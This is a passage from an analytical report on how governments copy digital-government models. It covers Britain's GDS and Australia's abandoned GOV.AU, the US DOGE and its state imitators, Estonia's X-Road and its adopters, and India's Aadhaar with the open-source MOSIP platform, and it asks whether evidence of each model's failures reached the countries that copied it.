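In March 2015, before Australia's office opened, the technology news site The Register described the British unit's mistakes in *Turnbull's model e-gov service is HIPSTER SHAMBLES*. GDS had designed an online visa service for individuals, with little thought for the businesses and universities that apply in bulk, and at one point visiting athletes looked likely to be refused entry. A rewrite of the tax authority's website had removed specialist material that people needed to understand the rules. The identity system that GDS was overseeing was late and unpopular with its intended users. The article's tone was mocking, and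 there is no evidence that Turnbull read it or thought the faults serious. But the information was public, specific and addressed to Australia, and the plan went ahead unchanged.

The office recruited its first director, Paul Shetler, from Britain, where he had worked for GDS and for the digital team at the Ministry of Justice. He asked several GDS colleagues to join him in Australia. In late 2016, one of the Australian team wrote on the GDS blog that they had "forked" the British service standard, meaning they had copied and edited it, and had cut it to 13 criteria. They had also moved to weekly assessments so that teams got more regular feedback.

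Australia also copied British software directly. Britain had built a Digital Marketplace, a website where public bodies buy technology services. The Australians started from its code and released a test version of their own in five weeks, months ahead of schedule. Two GDS staff flew to Sydney to help, and afterwards the two teams kept a joint list of planned improvements so that each country could use the other's work. The people who carried the code have described doing it, so this copying does not have to be inferred from when each country acted, as it usually does.

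GOV.AU was the most ambitious borrowing. It was modelled on GOV.UK and meant to replace more than 1,500 federal websites with one, organised by stage of life rather than by department. The office showed an early prototype in December 2015 and planned to release a public test version after August 2016, but never did. According to The Canberra Times, Angus Taylor, the minister then responsible for digital transformation, withdrew the proposal in August 2016, half an hour before the cabinet was due to discuss its next phase.

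The team had 53 people at the time. Taylor's office later gave its size as 12, while The Canberra Times reported that it had shrunk to nine. The two figures may refer to different dates. In October the government renamed the office the Digital Transformation Agency and moved Shetler to a less senior job. He resigned in November. The public did not learn until early 2017 that the single website had been abandoned, and even then the agency insisted that a changed version of the plan was still a priority.

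Officials and journalists have explained the decision differently. Taylor's office told the technology news site iTnews that the projected cost was too high, the work was too complex and the agencies had not agreed on the approach (*Australia will no longer get a single government website*).

The Canberra Times described a turf war. The Finance Department had spent several years on govCMS, its own system for government websites, signing up more than 50 departments and agencies and paying an American contractor tens of millions of dollars. In March 2016 it secured an announcement that GOV.AU would run on govCMS, but in August it still had serious reservations and urged Taylor to stop the project.

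Nerida O'Loughlin, who replaced Shetler, gave senators a gentler account, reported in iTnews' *Agency pushback killed Gov.au*. She said departments had shown strong interest in the 2015 prototype, but many had changed their minds by the time it became a real business case in mid-2016. They preferred to spend on sites where people carry out transactions rather than on sites that only give information. Shetler blamed a disagreement with Taylor, who he believed wanted the agency to make policy and stop building things.

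These accounts overlap more than they conflict. Finance was one of the agencies that did not agree, and because it had its own system, it had good reason to judge a rival system expensive. O'Loughlin's account explains why support faded as the plan became concrete, but the government had hired her to make peace with the departments, and a story about rivalry would not have helped her do that. The newspaper's account relies partly on unnamed sources.

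None of the explanations includes anything that had happened in Britain. Australia dropped a British model, but apparently not because of British results. The same party was in power throughout, and in Adam's simulation that kind of reversal pointed to outside influence, but here the reasons seem to have been domestic.

Before the collapse, Australia's unit was strong on paper. Clarke groups it with GDS as a body that sets rules from the top, and it had the favour of Turnbull, who was by then prime minister. His own department supported the GOV.AU proposal. But the unit lacked an advantage that GDS had enjoyed. When GDS arrived, hardly anyone was coordinating government IT, whereas the Australian office faced a powerful department with a working product and dozens of customers.

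Judging by the GDS blog, news of the setback was slow to reach Britain. The late-2016 post listed the prototype of a single government website among the Australian team's releases, more than three months after Taylor had stopped the project, and called the agency's wider remit "a big vote of confidence". The writer was thanking colleagues on GDS's fifth birthday and had little reason to list failures, but officials in other countries hear about such projects partly through posts like this.

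Verify is not among the borrowings listed in that post, and it is unclear whether the Australians drew on it later for their own identity checks. The British auditors reported in 2017, after Australia had taken the standard and the marketplace code. Australia is therefore not evidence that a government adopted Verify despite a bad audit, though Australian officials who considered it would have had a public warning about the system two years before the audit.

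### From digital service to DOGE

In an order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort he asked the businessman Elon Musk to lead. According to *DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, the order also moved the unit out of the president's budget office and made it a separate part of his executive office. Trump also created a temporary organisation inside the unit to carry out the DOGE programme, due to end on 4 July 2026.

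Trump kept the unit's old task of modernising government technology and added much larger ones. His orders of January and February 2025 required agency heads to work with DOGE teams on cutting staff, withdrawing regulations and reviewing contracts and grants. The American unit, created in 2014, had lacked the political backing and influence over spending that made GDS powerful. It gained both in 2025, for purposes that had little to do with better websites. Clarke had warned that such units could lose their funding or their appeal to recruits after a change of government. Nobody seems to have planned for the risk that a new government would convert one to another use, even though a small team close to the president, with technical staff who could be placed inside agencies, was well suited to it.

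In February 2025, DOGE began publishing its results on a web page it called the Wall of Receipts. By July 2026 the page listed $110 billion in claimed savings from cancelled contracts, grants and leases. GAO auditors could not verify the method behind 96% of the claimed grant savings (*DOGE Wall of Receipts*, 2026). Of the 264 leases on the page, 108 were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed. The page also included $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for IT services at military medical facilities, which the government never cancelled or reduced. DOGE did not answer the auditors' questions.

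The auditors found potential savings in some of the contracts they examined, and they did not show that DOGE saved nothing. But other governments could not use DOGE's headline figure as evidence, and the audit came out in August 2026, about a year and a half after the first states began copying DOGE.

### State versions of DOGE

Some states acted before the federal body existed. Louisiana's governor started a "fiscal responsibility" programme in December 2024, and governors were using the DOGE name before Trump signed the order. Two weeks after he signed it, States Newsroom's *Red states create their own DOGE efforts to cut state government* (2025) reported on several state efforts. By April 2025 the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, had counted 26 in *At least 26 states have launched their own version of DOGE*.

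That broad count includes governors' orders, laws and new legislative committees, and the institute strongly opposes all of them. MultiState, a firm that follows state politics for businesses, counted five states where the governor had acted by executive order and named five more with legislative committees. Most of the states involved had Republican leaders, which fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding on party control. Maryland was among the exceptions, with a Democratic governor running a "government modernisation" programme that the Washington Examiner's *Red states lean into cost-cutting brand with DOGE copycats* described as similar.

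Often only the name was new. Florida had had a task force on government efficiency since 2007, and South Carolina had set up a commission to reorganise its government in 1948. Iowa had merged agencies and cut 21 of them from the governor's cabinet before Trump returned to office, and its governor, Kim Reynolds, said the state had been "doing DOGE before DOGE was a thing". She created an Iowa DOGE task force about a month later. The governors of Florida and Oklahoma made nearly the same boast. A government that says it was already doing something and then adopts the fashionable name for it has copied the name, but probably not the policy.

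The state bodies also had much less power than the federal one. The Council of State Governments' *State-Level Efforts to Replicate Departments of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* found that they generally reviewed spending and made recommendations, and usually could not order cuts. The chair of the Texas committee said it had no authority to dismiss anyone. Iowa's task force, led by a lawyer from a farm equipment company, set no savings target. The Gazette reported that the task force discussed merging some of the state's 99 counties and bringing public employees' pay and benefits into line with the private sector.

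Oklahoma came closer to the federal design, with a chief adviser who had full access to agencies' budgets and IT systems. Its first report, covered in Route Fifty's *State-level DOGE work gathers speed* (2025), identified more than $157 million in federal health grants as duplicated, underused or larger than the state needed. Of this, $132 million was for tracking and testing for infectious diseases, according to The Independent. The Economic Policy Institute objected that Oklahoma was returning federal money, which saved nothing for its own budget, during outbreaks of measles and whooping cough. The state also opened a web portal for reporting waste, which many residents used to send song lyrics and insults, according to Truthout.

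Florida's task force looked mainly at local government. Its audits found spending of $75,000 on a hologram of Jacksonville's mayor and $572,000 on unconscious bias training in Hillsborough County. The state also said its DOGE had saved the federal government $900 million. According to the Economic Policy Institute, this was money for refugee resettlement and carbon reduction that Florida had turned down long before the task force existed. The federal DOGE made a similar mistake, counting decisions made before it was founded. Louisiana's governor claimed $70 million in savings in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

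Artificial intelligence appeared more in the announcements than in the results. MultiState found that groups in four states mentioned it. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, promised to use AI to "uncover hidden waste" in state agencies, but it was unclear how he or the others would do so. A bill in North Carolina proposed that the state auditor use AI to help decide which jobs to cut, and a South Carolina task force that predated the state's DOGE effort had argued for replacing 40% of public employees with AI bots. When Florida said it would apply "advanced technology" to county and municipal accounts, a village manager in Palm Beach County answered that the county auditor already did this work every year. AI tools that review regulations are discussed below.

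US states had their own, older evidence of what can go wrong when software replaces staff. In 2006 Indiana signed a $1.2 billion contract with technology companies, including IBM, to decide remotely who qualified for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid. Over three years the state turned down more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before, and the governor cancelled the contract. In Texas, 6,000 children wrongly lost Medicaid cover under a $900 million contract from 2005. The Economic Policy Institute cited both cases as a warning to the new offices. Both failures were well documented, but the offices of 2025 had different aims, and their founders may not have thought benefits software relevant to cutting budgets.

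### After the federal body closed

In November 2025 Scott Kupor, who ran the federal personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed, and Reuters concluded that it had disbanded eight months early (*Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025). Kupor then wrote that DOGE might lack central leadership but that its principles were "alive and well", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE's work was continuing inside agencies. The temporary organisation formally ended on 4 July 2026, but the renamed Digital Service that housed it was never abolished. The White House has said it will not publish a final assessment of what DOGE achieved.

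A state official could read the end as a failure or a finished job, since Trump's order had set an end date from the start. In the spring of 2025, MultiState had predicted that states might drop the brand as quickly as they had adopted it if the federal version became unpopular.

Florida kept its office open under the same name. Ferrechio (2026), in *The Washington Times* on 1 January, still described its audits as perhaps the most aggressive of the state efforts. Six months later, *Florida’s DOGE Is Working Thanks to DeSantis* (Miller, 2026) praised the office's work in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal. Both articles are sympathetic to the office, but they are good enough evidence of this. Oklahoma's division was due to end in 2026 under its original terms, so its closure would not show that the state had learned anything from Washington.

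Information about most of the other states is scarce after the end of 2025. Ferrechio reported that more than two dozen states had similar efforts, about the same as the count from the previous April. If these counts are right, few states joined after the first months and few visibly left. Worsening news from Washington could have ended the early rush, but state legislatures do much of their work in the first half of the year, and the states most inclined to copy Trump had probably already done so.

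## Estonia's data exchange system in other countries

Governments that adopt X-Road, Estonia's data exchange system, install working software, whereas most of the American states that borrowed the name DOGE copied little else. This makes it easy to confirm that a government has copied X-Road, but it is harder to find out how much the government uses it afterwards.

X-Road lets public agencies, banks and other organisations request records from each other's databases over the internet. Estonia launched the first version in 2001. An agency calculating a benefit can use X-Road to look up an applicant's address instead of asking the applicant for a certificate. Its promoters now present it as digital public infrastructure, meaning the shared state systems for identity, payments and data exchange that many services run on.

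### How two agencies exchange a record

Suppose a benefits office needs a person's registered address from the population register, and both organisations have joined X-Road. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which now develops X-Road, explains in *Standalone Security Server* that each organisation receives a certificate, a digital proof of identity from an approved authority, when it joins. Each organisation also runs a Security Server, a gateway between its own systems and the internet.

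According to X-Road's *Data exchange*, the request then goes through these steps:

1. The office's case system sends the request to the office's Security Server.
2. That server signs the request with the office's digital key, logs it and sends it over an encrypted connection to the register's Security Server.
3. The register's server verifies the request, logs it and passes it to the register.
4. The register returns the address to its own server, which signs and logs the reply and sends it back.
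5. The office's server verifies and logs the reply and hands it to the case system.

If any check fails, the exchange stops and the office gets an error message. No central database holds a copy of the address. A central server keeps the list of members, but the Security Servers fetch that list in the background and can work for hours or days without contacting the central server. The register decides who may query its data. Both sides regularly add time stamps to their logs so the signed messages can still serve as evidence years later.

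These checks establish which organisation asked for a record, but not whether the official had a good reason to ask. For that, Estonia relies partly on a data tracker that shows people who has viewed their information, but it covers only agencies that have connected to it. In October 2026 the justice ministry cut off the police and the Internal Security Service from a register that gives access to bank data, because they had missed the deadline for connecting to the tracker. The tax authority and the bailiffs had met it, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026).

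Estonia itself uses the system heavily. Nortal, an IT company, counted 3.87 billion requests in the public logs from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 21 million a day (*What is X-Road?*). That is roughly 16 a day for every resident, so most of them must be routine lookups between computers. Agencies querying other agencies made up 67% of the traffic. Companies were 723 of the 1,083 organisations in the logs but sent only 13% of the requests, and many of these companies were public hospitals. Nortal's *Facts & Figures* puts the share from private businesses at about 4.6%. Nortal used AI to help with the analysis and warns that it may contain errors. The number of requests also doesn't measure how many decisions were correct.

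### What Estonia already had

X-Road is useful only if two agencies can tell that their records refer to the same person. Every Estonian has a citizen number and a secure digital identity, and the population register feeds other databases through X-Road, according to *Estonia's digital diplomacy* (Hardy, 2024), a study based on interviews with officials and companies. The government issued the first identity cards in 2002 and made them compulsory. The law already treated digital signatures as equal to handwritten ones.

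Estonia's history also helped. After independence in 1991, each ministry built its own IT system, so the country had many databases to connect and no central one to protect. Hardy cites research that found officials could build a new government almost from scratch and develop services by trial and error. After Soviet and Nazi occupation, Estonians also had reasons to trust their young state.

Adopting X-Road outside Estonia requires, among other things, suitable laws, political leadership, technical expertise, enough money and a secure digital identity, according to Saputro, Pappel and colleagues (2020) in *Prerequisites for the adoption of the X-Road Interoperability and data exchange framework*. The code is free to download, but adopters have to supply all of these themselves.

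### Finland and Iceland

Finland had most of these conditions and copied the system openly. In August 2013 its government decided to build a national exchange layer without delay and to make full use of cooperation with Estonia, according to the Finnish Ministry of Finance's *Kansallinen palveluarkkitehtuuri* (2014). Governments rarely name the country they are copying in such a decision. Officials from both countries then sat on a joint working group, and the relationship soon became a partnership of equals, according to the project's final report, *Palveluväylä-hanke Loppuraportti* (2018).

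In 2017 Estonia and Finland founded the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS) in Tallinn, and it took over development of the code the following year. Some people moved with the software. Petteri Kivimäki, for example, worked on the Finnish side until early 2017 and was writing for the institute's blog by 2018. Anyone may use and change the code free of charge, but Estonia keeps the trademark.

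Finland and Estonia connected their systems in 2018. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Union site on shared public software, organisations in either country can now use services in the other as if they belonged to the same system. The head of Estonia's Information System Authority told Hirdaramani, in *Estonia's X-Road*, that linking the population registers had exposed people who claimed to live in both Helsinki and Tallinn and drew benefits from both cities, but he did not say how many.

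The Finnish government included the exchange layer in Suomi.fi, a package of shared services it built between 2014 and 2017. By the programme's own account, it delivered its main results on time and under budget. But the National Audit Office of Finland found that use varied considerably between services and that developers needed to pay more attention to what customers wanted (*Current status and development of the services*).

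In a follow-up to that audit, the National Audit Office of Finland (2024) judged the strategic goals for the services too general to give much guidance on their development. Officials were already preparing changes to the 2016 law that required certain authorities to use the exchange layer, and in 2025 the government sent parliament a bill to end that requirement. One reason the Finnish Ministry of Finance (2025) gave was that the agency running the services and some of the bodies using them had savings targets.

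If Finland ended the duty to use the layer, agencies that find it useful could keep using it. But Finland had the money, the expertise and a direct link to Estonia, and it still came to doubt that every authority should have to use the system. Nothing in these documents links the change to trouble in Estonia.

Iceland joined the institute after it was founded and now has two seats on its board, according to Digital Iceland's *Iceland attends NIIS meeting in Tallin* (2025). Iceland is also rich, and its people trust their government. Yet Hardy describes its online services as fairly new, with a citizens' app available only since 2021, and cites research attributing slow innovation to a "zero-error" culture.

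Hardy finds a clear financial case for linking Estonia with Finland, because many Estonians work there, but a weaker one for linking it with Iceland. Both countries benefit from the association, Iceland because Estonia is a famous digital state and Estonia because Iceland is Nordic. This resembles emulation, although Iceland also gets a working data exchange layer.

### How Estonia promotes its model

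Estonia wants other countries to copy its data exchange system. Hardy calls this digital diplomacy, the use of technology to build influence and closer relations with other governments. One consultant told him that Estonia needed "a critical mass" of users abroad to show Brussels that its model worked across borders, because a different European standard could make it obsolete. Others linked the effort to Estonia's wish to be seen as Nordic instead of post-Soviet.

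The model spreads abroad through a showroom in Tallinn, an annual conference, a master's programme, the former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves and the e-Governance Academy, which advises foreign governments (Välba, 2016, *Improving Knowledge Transfer Processes of e-Governance Competence*). Before a country installs X-Road, the academy gives it a questionnaire on its databases, laws and digital identity. The questionnaire covers the conditions X-Road needs, but a government can go ahead without meeting them.

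Aid and private firms have also helped spread Estonia's approach. European Union money helped pay for Ukraine's exchange layer, Trembita. The Estonian company Cybernetica sells a commercial alternative based on X-Road, and Hardy lists Ukraine, Namibia, Benin and Greenland among its users.

Hirdaramani reports that over 20 countries, including Namibia, have adapted X-Road. Hardy lists Namibia as a user of Cybernetica's product instead, so the total probably includes users of both systems. It also includes Brazil, where only a few of the 26 states have used X-Road and one of those has stopped. Neither Hirdaramani nor Hardy gives traffic figures for Namibia or Ukraine. Hardy cites research which found that Ukraine's rapid digitalisation helped the state stay in touch with citizens after the Russian invasion of 2022, but that finding covers much more than Trembita, Ukraine's data exchange system.

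### Piauí and other Latin American adopters

The governor of Piauí, a state in north-eastern Brazil, visited Estonia and saw X-Road in use. Within six months the state had its own version and a web portal for citizens that connected more than ten organisations (X-Road's *Scaling interoperability across levels of governance and states in Brazil*).

The visit may have mattered less than this sequence suggests. By X-Road's account, it prompted Piauí to speed up its adoption, which implies that the state was already interested. The Brazilian company X-Via also brought experience from other states. Probably the governor supplied the political push and the company supplied the know-how.

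The article follows several other adopters in the region, and they did not all fare as well:

| Adopter | Start | Position when the article appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Mato Grosso, Brazil | 2019 | Official system by decree, extending to municipalities |
| Piauí, Brazil | After the governor's visit | Adding services to its portal |
| Amapá, Brazil | One of the first Brazilian states | Stopped using it |
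| Querétaro, Mexico | Live in June 2022 | Still a test version, waiting for political support and money |
| Quintana Roo, Mexico | Late 2020 | Paused after the pandemic |
| City of Buenos Aires, Argentina | Pilot in 2022, first uses in mid-2023 | Planning more services |

Querétaro went from first talks to a live system in a few months. It used X-Road to keep its databases on social benefits up to date, and the consultant on the project reported faster and more reliable services. But local staff lacked the skills to run and adapt the software, and support for the project depended on who was in government. Quintana Roo built its version to track hospital admissions and medical supplies during the pandemic, but the system lost political support when the emergency passed.

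Both Mexican states would count as successes if the only test were whether they had installed X-Road. Buenos Aires had already spent years on digital reform, but it took about two years to go from first exploring X-Road to first using it. It had to fit the system into a network of some 4,000 servers and train its staff.

Even in Mato Grosso, the most established Brazilian adopter, some officials complained that the security checks made exchanges slower than direct connections between databases. The response was to explain why the checks mattered instead of changing the software. Officials who bypassed the checks would lose the signed logs that make X-Road worth copying.

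Amapá's project counts as a failure under the definition used here because its owner abandoned it. The article attributes this to changing political priorities and budget limits. Changes in priorities and funding also explain the stalled Mexican projects, and none of the three is reported to have acted on bad news from Estonia or another adopter.

### Azerbaijan's mobile identity

Estonians helped Azerbaijan develop an exchange system similar to X-Road. Hardy suggests Azerbaijan may be X-Road's most controversial user, since Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed the country as "not free". Linked registers are at least as useful to a government that faces little scrutiny as to one that faces more.

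An exchange system also needs a way to identify the people who use services built on it. Estonians then helped to supply Azerbaijan with one, a mobile identity called Asan Imza ("easy signature"), which began as a pilot in 2013. Asgarova's master's thesis, *E-Government Technology Transfer Project from Developed to Developing Countries* (2021), traces the transfer, drawing on interviews with people from Azerbaijan's tax service and from B.est Solutions, the Estonian company that supplied the mobile identity.

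Her interviewees disagree about who started it. One from the company called it a purely private initiative, prompted by personal roots in Azerbaijan and a wish to prove that Estonian systems could work elsewhere. One from the tax service said the service had proposed it, to cut paperwork and contact between officials and taxpayers. An earlier Azerbaijani scheme required a computer, a card reader and special software, and few people used it.

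Asan Imza stores a person's digital keys on a mobile phone's SIM card. The user enters one PIN to log in and another to make a legally binding signature. It works on basic phones and old networks, which suited a country where many villages lacked fast internet.

The company kept the technical principle and redesigned much of the rest. One interviewee put the Estonian share at 20%. In Estonia each mobile operator had run its own service, whereas Azerbaijan's three operators shared one. Estonia moved to a shared service in 2014. The company says it did so after seeing Azerbaijan's, which would mean that Estonia learned from a country that had adopted its system. The dates fit, but the claim comes from the supplier.

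Other changes made up for what Azerbaijan lacked. An Estonian service provider can check in the registers whether someone may sign for a company. Azerbaijan's registers were not connected well enough for that, and business secrecy law blocked access to some of the information. The designers therefore put the person's role into the certificate, with separate versions for citizens, businesses and civil servants.

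Some users also did things the designers had not planned for, such as giving away their PIN codes or letting employees use their certificates, so a signature did not prove who had signed. The company added a portal where owners could see past transactions and block some services. For people without internet access, the tax service's call centre filled in the form by phone. Staff might ask a farmer how many tomatoes he had sold and at what price, and he would then confirm the declaration with his PIN.

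By 2018, according to the e-Governance Academy, Azerbaijan had issued more than 700,000 certificates and users had made over 60 million transactions. By 2020 transactions had passed 90 million. But the state had made Asan Imza compulsory for important business tasks. For example, employers faced penalties if they did not register employment contracts electronically, and some tax documents could only be filed electronically. The figures therefore reflect how firmly the government enforced the rule as well as how useful people found the system. In 2021 the company was still looking for ways to attract ordinary citizens.

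Asgarova's eight interviews were all with people from the supplier or the tax service, and none were with users. Her thesis is so good evidence of how the system changed when Azerbaijan adopted it, but much weaker evidence of how well it works for the people who have to use it.

### Who publishes the results

Many accounts of Estonia's model come from people who helped to spread it. The consultant who described the Mexican projects worked on them for an Estonian company and is an expert at the e-Governance Academy. The main source on the Brazilian states is a manager at X-Via. Välba's thesis co-supervisor had ties to the academy, and she thanked the academy for sharing its knowledge.

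Heiko Vainsalu, a co-author of the study by Saputro and colleagues, had represented Estonia's Information System Authority in the working group with Finland. NIIS also takes part in setting international standards of good practice. According to NIIS, its chief executive joined a United Nations advisory board on safeguards for digital public infrastructure in August 2025.

X-Road's own article did report Amapá's withdrawal and the stalled Mexican projects, but it blamed politics, money and a lack of local skills, and recommended more support for the projects. An outside evaluator might also have asked whether a state with few specialists needed such a complex system.

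Estonia's promoters estimate that digital signatures alone save the country about 2% of its national income. Hardy cites Wolfgang Drechsler, who argues that the costs of going digital offset some of the savings and calls the official story a "fairy tale". Hardy also cites a study of the Faroe Islands, a partner of NIIS, that found digitalisation there would not necessarily reduce costs or bureaucracy. He is independent of the organisations he studied, but he lived in Estonia for about two years and notes that the people he interviewed often spoke with great pride. The Finnish auditors are the only public auditors among these sources, and they examined the whole Suomi.fi package, so even their reports contain little about X-Road by itself.

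### Estonian failures and the response abroad

The best-known failure in Estonia's digital state was a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards, which Czech researchers found in 2017. With enough computing power, an attacker could have worked out a card's secret key from its public one and then signed documents in the owner's name. The government announced the problem in September and in November blocked the affected certificates until their owners renewed them. No one is known to have exploited the flaw.

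Finland still linked its exchange layer to Estonia's the year after the news. This is weak evidence that Finland ignored it, because the flaw was in the cards' chips, not in X-Road, and Finland had its own means of identifying people. Use of Azerbaijan's mobile identity also kept growing, but its keys were on SIM cards and many businesses had to use it. A fair test of whether the news affected other countries would need one that had copied the cards.

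More recent incidents are too new to have affected adopters much. In September 2026 Estonian police detained a man suspected of illegally downloading patients' data, according to *Полиция расследует крупную утечку данных пациентов* (2026) in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The case has no known link to X-Road, which protects records in transit but not copies that an organisation stores carelessly.

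Finland has rejected online voting, one part of the Estonian model, although Hardy judges that it had the expertise and systems to introduce it quickly. It dropped its plans for electronic voting after its own trial went badly and the public reacted against it.

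## India's digital identity system and the countries that adopted its design

Estonia's exchange system relies on every citizen having a number. In 2009 India set out to give each of its residents a twelve-digit number, called Aadhaar, linked to their name, fingerprints and iris scans. By March 2026 the government had generated more than 1.44 billion of these numbers, according to its Press Information Bureau.

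Aadhaar is a better test of whether news of failure spreads than X-Road or Britain's digital unit, because the timing is clearer. In September 2018, a judge of India's Supreme Court described the system's harms at length in a dissent. That same year, an institute in Bangalore launched an open-source platform that other countries can use to build similar systems. Nearly every government that adopted the platform could have known about India's problems beforehand.

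### How the number works

To enrol, a resident gives a name, date of birth, gender and address, and has a photograph, fingerprints and iris scans taken. The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, compares the new scans with those of everyone already enrolled and issues a number if it finds no match. This search should stop anyone from getting two numbers.

A different check takes place whenever someone uses the number. At a ration shop, which sells subsidised grain, the customer gives the number and puts a finger on a reader. The reader sends the number and the fingerprint to the central database, which compares the print with the one stored under that number and returns a yes or no.

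Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the software scores how similar they are and accepts any score above a threshold as a match. Anand Venkatanarayanan, an Indian security expert, explained the difficulty of setting that threshold in evidence summarised in the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). If it is very strict, people can enrol twice, because age and manual work change their fingers, and if it is loose, the system wrongly matches some new applicants with people already enrolled and refuses them.

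The size of the database makes this worse. If a newcomer is compared with $n$ records, and each comparison has a chance $f$ of producing a false match, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^n \approx nf \quad \text{when } nf \text{ is small.}$$

With a billion records, a hypothetical false-match rate of one in 100 billion comparisons would still wrongly flag about 1% of newcomers as already enrolled. Checking several fingers and both irises lowers the rate. At the ration shop, the system compares each customer with only one record, so false matches matter little. The main danger there is that the scanner rejects genuine customers with worn fingerprints, which are most common among labourers and old people.

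### How it became a condition for welfare

The Indian government introduced Aadhaar as a voluntary proof of identity for people who had no documents. Only about 0.01% of those who enrolled had none, according to the lawyer Shruti Trikanad in *The Aadhaar Paradox* (2026). Officials also expected it to remove "ghosts", invented or duplicate beneficiaries whose benefits someone else collects. They gradually tied SIM cards, bank accounts, tax numbers and cash transfers to people's Aadhaar numbers. Parliament gave the system a legal basis in 2016 through a money bill, a type of bill for tax and spending that receives limited scrutiny.

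In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others* (2018), five judges of the Supreme Court of India ruled on the new Aadhaar law. The majority let the government require Aadhaar for welfare benefits but struck down mandatory linking to mobile phones. It accepted that nobody would lose a benefit because of a failed scan, since people could prove their identity in another way. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and found the whole scheme unconstitutional, partly because it had already shut out people entitled to benefits.

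### The Jharkhand trial

The best evidence on such exclusion comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where the state government introduced biometric checks in the subsidised food programme. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the reform with a randomised trial covering about 15 million people, in which randomly chosen sub-districts started the checks earlier than others.

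Requiring a fingerprint did not by itself reduce leakage, the grain the state pays for that never reaches its intended recipients, and it made collecting food slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less food.

In 2017 the state introduced what it called reconciliation. It used the readers' records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced the shop's next delivery by that amount. Leakage fell substantially, but so did the amount that genuine customers received, because shopkeepers who no longer had that grain passed part of the shortage on to them. Across the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

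Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to ghosts. The same economists surveyed a sample and found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The 88% figure comes from a survey, not from the randomised comparison, and the total of 1.5 to 2 million includes people who lost their food only temporarily. Even so, the reform counts as a failure under the definition used here, although corruption fell.

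The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors thought Muralidharan and his co-authors had been too kind to the reform. *Balancing corruption and exclusion* calls the summary of the findings misleading and the reform "pain without gain", and argues that the short spell of reconciliation did not change that diagnosis. Muralidharan and his co-authors defended their reading. Both sides accept that people entitled to food went without, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give reconciliation, which saved grain but did not last.

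### Evidence of benefits

The Indian government combines Aadhaar with bank accounts and mobile phones to pay benefits straight into people's accounts. Its Press Information Bureau says this has reduced middlemen, delays and leakage, but does not compare the results with places that kept the old methods.

In an earlier experiment, the Jharkhand researchers randomised the introduction of biometric smartcards across 158 sub-districts of Andhra Pradesh, home to 19 million people (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014, *Building State Capacity*). The cards were used to pay pensions and wages from a public employment scheme. They made payments faster, more predictable and less corrupt without reducing access to the programmes. The cards were a state project separate from Aadhaar, but both used biometric identification.

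Officials in Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no working card. That probably explains much of the difference from Jharkhand, though the two programmes also differed in what they delivered and how. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar reviewed both studies, and their first policy suggestion was to build in safeguards. The Supreme Court's majority had assumed that such a safeguard existed everywhere. Trikanad judges that the court's limits have been porous in practice.

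### An open-source version for other countries

Governments that admired Aadhaar asked India for a similar system, but the Indian state owned the code and did not share it. Several donors therefore paid the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore to build the Modular Open Source Identity Platform, or MOSIP. In *Lessons Learned*, a case study for the Digital Impact Alliance, Hariharan (2024) writes that MOSIP mimics key features of Aadhaar. The alliance favours shared public software, and Hariharan is sympathetic to the project but frank about what MOSIP cannot control.

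| | Aadhaar | MOSIP |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One number per resident, checked by biometrics | The same |
| Code | Owned by the Indian government | Free to use and change |
| Who installs it | The Indian authority | The adopter's own staff, or a contractor it picks |
| Legal limits | The 2016 Act and the Supreme Court's ruling | Whatever law the adopter has |
| Development paid for by | The Indian state | Foundations and Norway's aid agency |

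MOSIP's donors were the Gates Foundation, Tata Trust, Omidyar Network, the Norwegian aid agency Norad and the Pratiksha Trust, run by a co-founder of the software company Infosys. Biometric Update's *MOSIP's growth examined as Asian digital identity schemes expand in reach, applications* put their total funding then at about $18.8 million, including $10 million from Gates, $4 million from Omidyar and $1 million from Pratiksha. Hariharan later put initial grants at about $28 million and the yearly budget at $5 to 7 million. The first phase was estimated at $800,000 but cost $8 million, and the donors kept paying. Adopting governments pay for their own rollouts, at roughly $2 per identity issued.

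Some of the people also came from Aadhaar. Nandan Nilekani, another Infosys co-founder and the first head of the Aadhaar authority, advised the team not to write any code until it had one or two governments as clients.

MOSIP's president, S. Rajagopalan, says a system can spread in several ways, such as by charity or by government order. He chose what he calls organised diffusion, the way companies build up distribution for a product. When the team gave an online talk in 2018, it noticed that people had logged in from the Philippines, where it was three in the morning. The team followed up, and the Philippines became one of the first adopters. MOSIP also ran pilots and advised governments for free, and it trained contractors. The largest contractors resisted at first because they sold their own identity products, so the team trained smaller ones.

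The changes from Aadhaar mostly address cost, dependence on a single supplier, and privacy. As supplied, the software lets officials check a fingerprint against one named record but does not let police search the whole database for a print from a crime scene. But a government can remove this limit because the code is open source.

MOSIP also asks governments to let people choose whether to enrol, set up complaint procedures and pass data protection laws. These principles are in its agreement with each country but are not legally binding. Hariharan compares MOSIP to a car maker that can recommend how to drive but cannot enforce it. Most of the harm in Jharkhand came from rules about who lost a ration card and how much grain a shop received, which a government has to decide whatever identity software it uses.

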